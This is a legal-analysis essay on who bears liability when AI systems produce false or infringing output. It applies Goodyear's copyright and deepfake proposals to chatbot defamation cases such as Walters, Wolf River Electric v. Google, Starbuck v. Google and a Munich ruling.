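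The professor agrees with Goodyear that developers should not be liable for every infringing output. Measures that block infringement also block legitimate uses, and a developer gains much less from those uses than society does, so a developer facing such liability would block too much. But the professor considers a duty to respond to individual notices too weak, because developers shape the overall risk through their initial design choices. The professor instead proposes a negligence standard, under which a developer would not be liable for infringing output if it had taken reasonable design precautions. Copyright law currently has no such standard, but defamation law does, at least for private plaintiffs, so the objection is stronger against applying Goodyear's scheme to defamation.

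### Riehl's request under Goodyear's test

Goodyear's essay does not mention defamation. He suggests his proposal has broader implications for AI liability, but applying it to *Walters* is an inference from his reasoning, and he has not endorsed the result.

Riehl seems a lot like Shane. Riehl asked for a summary of a real complaint, not for an accusation against Walters. His prompts contributed to the false output, as Shane's prompt contributed to his lyrics, but Goodyear is concerned with users who were trying to get the unlawful result. A user who asks for a made-up arrest record for a named politician would be a much better candidate for the cause of the output. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would even find actual malice when someone designs a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true.

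Whether OpenAI caused the accusation depends on which outputs a court counts. Most of ChatGPT's answers did not defame anyone, so it was not "almost guaranteed" to do so. A plaintiff might count only requests to summarise a web page that ChatGPT could not open. A high rate of invention would be easier to show for those requests, and easier to prevent. Even then, the same prompts did not produce the accusation again the next day. Overall, OpenAI does not seem to meet Goodyear's standard for a developer that caused the output.

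That leaves the AI system as the cause of the output. OpenAI would be liable only if it had encouraged the accusation or had learned of it and failed to act, and Walters sued without telling OpenAI first. He would therefore lose, as he did in Georgia, but the court would not need to decide whether a reader could believe ChatGPT despite its disclaimers.

The result is worse for Anna Berg, the bookkeeper. Under existing law, she can argue that the developer was negligent even before anyone complained. If a court adopted Goodyear's entire scheme, she would have to notify the developer first, and by then the employer might have hired somebody else.

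The user's role also differs between copyright and defamation. A person can infringe copyright by making a copy that nobody else sees, so it makes sense to ask whether Shane or Anthropic made the copy. Defamation depends on who published the statement, and Riehl only received it. In a case like his, only the developer or the AI system could have published the statement, unless the user later passes it on.

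### Fault and a system with no evident state of mind

Much of the appeal of Goodyear's proposal comes from the severity of copyright law. If a court names Anthropic as the direct infringer, Anthropic is liable however careful it was, so the volition requirement matters a great deal. In defamation, the plaintiff must still prove negligence or actual malice even if a court names OpenAI as the publisher of a false accusation. Because a careful developer already has this defence, there is much less reason to protect it by treating someone else as the defendant.

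Fault would also be harder to assess if the AI were the defendant. If a human assistant had told Riehl that a document would not open and then summarised it anyway, a jury could easily infer that the assistant was reckless about the truth. It is far from clear that ChatGPT's earlier replies show similar recklessness. Ayres and Balkin, who use the *Walters* complaint as an example, think it "makes no sense" to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, because it has no intentions. A corporation has no mind either, but courts can look at what its employees knew.

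If a public figure must prove the publisher's actual malice, and the publisher is an AI system that cannot have any, then nobody has committed defamation and OpenAI has no wrong to be secondarily liable for. Goodyear's fiction of the system as a legal person, which keeps secondary liability possible in copyright, would then rule it out in public figures' defamation cases unless courts also changed the fault requirement.

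Ayres and Balkin propose such a change. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human speaker would be liable only for knowledge or recklessness. Like Brown, they borrow from product liability, and a warning would not excuse a careless design. They argue that the actual-malice rule exists so that people are not afraid to speak, and that software has no such fear. But the company that offers the software does, and if it faced negligence claims from every politician, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss them, which is the overblocking that the Texas professor predicts for copyright. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally change the standard, since a newspaper that defames someone with actual malice is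 liable even if its readers wanted the story. That reply does not settle whether courts should lower the standard.

Legal personality for AI faces a more direct obstacle in some states. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing human responsibility for AI systems, cites statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to AI. Copyright is federal law, but defamation is mostly state law, so such a statute could prevent a state court from treating an AI as a legal person in a claim like Berg's.

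Notice-and-revision carries over to defamation better than the rest of Goodyear's proposal, and it does not require treating the AI as a defendant. It resembles Volokh's notice rule, and *Cox* restricts it only in copyright. Revision would be harder in defamation, however. Anthropic can compare new lyrics with "Love Story," but a chatbot can word the accusation against Berg in many ways, and a filter that blocks her name would block true statements as well. The developer would also have to judge whether a complaint was honest, because a real embezzler would have reason to complain too.

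## Reputational harm and who counts as publisher, 2025 to 2026

In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear turns from copyright to reputation. In one of his examples, the athletic director of a Maryland high school made a fake recording of the principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs. The principal faced death threats and was briefly suspended. The harm resembles that caused when a chatbot falsely reports that someone was convicted of a crime, but a person made this recording on purpose. Goodyear mainly asks what the law should require of the online platforms where such fakes spread.

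### The portable camera

Goodyear starts his answer with the portable camera. George Eastman introduced the Kodak, the first commercially successful one, in 1888 with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest." Strangers could now photograph people in the street, and the new mass-market newspapers could show the pictures to a huge audience. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, responded with an article proposing a legal right to privacy.

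Some courts initially rejected the idea, including New York's highest court, which ruled against Abigail Roberson after a flour company put her picture on 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The public was outraged, and in 1903 the state legislature passed a law against such uses. Most states now recognise some version of this claim, usually called the right of publicity, which gives people legal control over the use of their name, image and likeness.

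Goodyear (2026) draws two lessons from the comparison in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, a shorter piece that Lawfare published on 27 March. The law has to address the spread of a likeness as well as its creation, and recognise harm to dignity as well as lost money. He focuses mainly on spread because courts rarely ban a technology that has lawful uses, filters that block harmful deepfakes but allow legitimate ones are hard to build, and a fake that only its maker sees does much less damage.

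That emphasis suits deepfakes better than chatbot answers. Anna Berg, the bookkeeper, can lose a job over a false answer even if it never spreads beyond the employer.

### What Goodyear says about defamation

In the journal article, Goodyear accepts that a deepfake could sometimes support a defamation claim, but he sees two difficulties. Public figures must prove actual malice, and the line between a statement of fact and a lawful opinion is unclear. A deepfake can also humiliate someone who cannot prove either falsity or malice. In a footnote, he adds that public figures' defamation claims are constitutional because of the actual-malice requirement. He doesn't extend these remarks to chatbots that hallucinate.

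His larger objection is that a victim's lawsuit against the person who posted a deepfake may take years and costs more than most people can afford, and copies stay online in the meantime. The platform could remove the post much sooner, but Section 230 protects it from a defamation claim even if it does nothing.

### The right of publicity as a way around Section 230

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property," so it does not block copyright and trademark claims. Those claims rarely help the victim of a deepfake, because the photographer usually owns the copyright in a picture and few people have a trademark in their own face. Goodyear proposes using the right of publicity instead, since courts increasingly describe it as intellectual property.

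Goodyear lists four elements: the defendant's use of the plaintiff's identity, an advantage to the defendant, lack of consent, and a resulting injury. States differ most on the second. New York requires a use for advertising or trade, while California's common law accepts any advantage to the defendant, "commercially or otherwise." Goodyear prefers California's version because a commercial test would exclude most sexual deepfakes and most political lies, and would mainly protect celebrities.

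Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers the right of publicity. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read "intellectual property" to mean only federal intellectual property. The right of publicity is state law, so on that reading Section 230 blocks the claim. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* in 2021, though the case settled before any court decided what Facebook should have done. Federal trial courts in New Hampshire, Ohio and Florida have also allowed such claims. In 2023, however, a federal trial court in New York held that the exception did not apply because the state's statute protects the person, not property.

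The New York ruling exposes a tension in the proposal. Goodyear needs the right of publicity to count as intellectual property, so that Section 230 does not bar claims, and to protect dignity, so that it covers the harm. But courts came to see it as property largely because they treated it as an economic right. In its only decision on the subject, a 1977 case about a television broadcast of a human cannonball's act, the Supreme Court compared the right to patents and copyrights and said the claim had little to do with feelings or reputation. Goodyear searched for cases that discuss the right together with intellectual property and found more than 220, of which only eleven mention dignity. The right could serve both purposes in principle, but he is asking courts to depart from how they have usually treated it.

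### Notice and takedown

If the exception applied, Goodyear expects platforms to adopt notice and takedown, under which a service must remove unlawful material once notified or risk liability. His model is *Tiffany v. eBay*, a 2010 trademark case about counterfeit jewellery. The court held that eBay would be liable only if it knew of specific infringing listings and left them up. A platform would likewise have to act on a victim's notice but would not have to search for deepfakes itself. Courts might also require it to block identical copies of a deepfake it had already removed.

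Little precedent supports holding platforms liable for their users' violations of the right of publicity. Goodyear relies mainly on a 2002 decision by a federal court in California and on general principles of common law. Under *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, knowledge alone does not make an internet provider liable for its customers' copyright infringement. That ruling may make courts more reluctant to create a new duty based on notice, though it concerned neither trademark nor the right of publicity.

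Goodyear contrasts his proposal with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The Act covers no other deepfakes, has no exceptions for parody or matters of public concern, and leaves enforcement against platforms to the government. Under the right of publicity, victims could sue for themselves, and courts would weigh their interests against free speech. Courts already use at least five tests to do this. Under one, based on whether the defendant transformed the likeness into something new, an artist lost a case over T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges. The maker of trading cards that caricatured baseball players won a similar case on free-speech grounds.

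Goodyear would add counternotices, which let the person who posted the material answer the complaint. This matters because people could use the system to suppress true recordings by calling them fake. But only courts apply the balancing tests, and Goodyear admits that platforms generally remove content before investigating, if they investigate at all, so much lawful speech could be removed before a judge considered it.

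### Anna Berg and the four elements

Goodyear's argument about Section 230 concerns content that users post. In the Lawfare article he writes that the statute protects platforms from liability for most of their *users'* torts, but he does not say whether it protects a chatbot's own words. His opening example comes close to that question, because Grok, xAI's AI tool, generated millions of sexualised deepfakes on X, the social network into which it is integrated. But Goodyear describes users posting images to a platform, and does not ask whether generating the images changes the company's position. His statement that platforms cannot be liable for defamation therefore does not support the claim that OpenAI or Google cannot be liable for what their systems write.

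He also defines deepfakes as images, video or audio, so applying his four elements to a text answer is an inference. Suppose Berg loses a job because of the chatbot's false answer about her. The chatbot used her name, she did not consent, and she was injured. The remaining element, advantage, is harder to show because the developer earns money by answering questions but gains almost nothing from using Berg's name in particular. Her claim would probably fail in New York, which requires that the use be for advertising or trade.

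California's broader test might help Berg, but part of Goodyear's defense of it doesn't fit her case. He argues that whoever makes a deepfake chooses the victim for a reason, such as money, revenge or lust. Nobody chose Berg as a victim, since the user wanted to know about her and the developer had probably never heard of her.

A further problem is that none of the four elements requires the statement to be false. If a chatbot's use of Berg's name is enough, a correct answer that lost her a job would meet them too, and only the free-speech tests would separate lies from accurate information. Those tests would probably favour the developer more than the maker of a deepfake. Goodyear notes that courts find violations more readily when a defendant uses an image without surrounding words, and he thinks news reporting should remain lawful, especially if it names the subject only in words. Berg's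 right of publicity claim therefore looks weak. She may not need it, because its main advantage is that it avoids Section 230, which may not protect the developer's own output anyway.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Goodyear distinguishes making a false depiction from spreading it, but this distinction does not hold when one company does both. Google, for example, uses its Gemini model to generate summaries called AI Overviews and displays them above the ordinary search results. People see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot, and many may search for the same name.

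Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 (*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC*). The company alleges that in September 2024 its employees found an AI-generated summary about a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The summary accused Wolf River of deceptive sales practices, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees.

The summary cited four web pages. According to Wolf River, none reported that the attorney general was suing the company, and two did not mention Wolf River. Those two, a notice from the attorney general and a local news article, were about an April 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies. The model probably combined that lawsuit with pages about Wolf River, though the complaint cannot establish how the error arose.

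On the facts alleged, Section 230 looks like a weak defence for Google. Google could argue that it only summarised information supplied by other websites, and that would be a good argument if one of the pages had falsely accused Wolf River. But each page could be accurate, and the false part is the connection between them, which no other "information content provider" supplied.

Unlike Mark Walters, who admitted he had suffered no damages, Wolf River can point to lost business. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts after their Google searches turned up a supposed settlement with the attorney general, and that Wolf River tried and failed to correct the results with Google's own tools. Wolf River would usually have to prove only negligence if a court treats it as a private plaintiff. Its attempts to correct the results could help show negligence,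 depending on what information they gave Google and whether a reasonable company would have acted on it.

The summaries quoted in the complaint also show how hard it is to filter an accusation that an AI system can word in many ways. One describes a current lawsuit, another describes a 2022 lawsuit against Wolf River "along with other solar companies," and a third calls Wolf River a solar lender, although it lends no money. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the first would have missed the other two. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit," which could lead people to the accusation even if they had typed only the company's name.

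Four of the company's officers are also plaintiffs, and Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes that some of the AI Overviews named them. The right of publicity belongs to individuals, so under Goodyear's approach only the officers could attempt a claim, not the company that lost the contracts.

Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to return it to state court. That request was still pending when Lambert wrote about the case. Its status in December 2026 is unclear.

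### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. In a detailed ruling on 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). As with the early ruling in *Walters*, Adams took the plaintiff's allegations as true without testing them.

Starbuck says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. The employee wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. To show that Google had notice, his lawyers rely mainly on two letters that reached its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

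He is suing over 22 outputs produced between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations that he raped a minor, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication or actual malice. On publication, it argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements and that Google's disclaimers would prevent a reasonable reader from relying on them. Google did not invoke Section 230 in the motion or argue that somebody else was the publisher, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

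Adams found the allegations about recipients sufficient. Two people had asked Starbuck about accusations they got from Google's AI, and he alleged that his children and colleagues had also received false statements. He also relied on the AI's output, which put the number of users it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams answered that the figure was at least possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. Federal courts apply a higher standard, requiring a claim to be plausible.

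The figure deserves very little weight as evidence. A chatbot can invent a precise number of users just as it can invent a criminal record, and nothing in the opinion shows that it had access to Google's records. The same goes for another output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams declined to rule out that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately, but called the theory "sensational" and left it for discovery. If Google's records confirmed such a bias, Google would have chosen Starbuck as a target, much as the maker of a deepfake chooses a victim, and the case would have little in common with an ordinary hallucination.

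The letters better support the claim of actual malice. Both arrived before any of the 22 outputs, so Google may have known about the problem and had time to act. Neither side gave the court copies, but Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output. Starbuck will eventually have to prove something like that, because the people responsible for the publication must themselves have had the required state of mind.

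It matters which accusations the letters covered, because warning Google about one false accusation does not inform it that a different one is false. Four of the 22 outputs placed Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he had sued Meta about six months earlier because its chatbot generated the same falsehood, but he later dropped that case. If the letters to Google mentioned this accusation, those four outputs would be among his strongest evidence. A new story about a shooting would be much harder to connect to an earlier warning.

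Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished that case because the Georgia court ruled after discovery and had evidence of which disclaimers the reader had seen, while the wording and prominence of Google's disclaimers were not yet in evidence. Delaware law also does not require the reader to have believed the statement. Disclaimers could still help Google later, but the opinion makes it harder for a developer to end a Delaware case at the outset just by pointing to them.

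No final judgment is known as of December 2026, and the ruling, like *Walters*, leaves open whether Section 230 protects AI output.

### The Munich ruling

A Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Utah Independent reposted, reports that the court held Google directly liable. The article presents the ruling as a challenge to the idea that AI answers merely compile other people's content.

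Google could use the same idea in the Wolf River case, but the ruling is only indirect support for an American plaintiff. A German court does not apply Section 230 or the actual-malice rule, so it can hold a company responsible without deciding the two questions that make these cases hardest in the United States. Its treatment of the summary as Google's own statement applies more readily to American cases, because it depends on how the product works. Google said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal, and no result is known as of December 2026.
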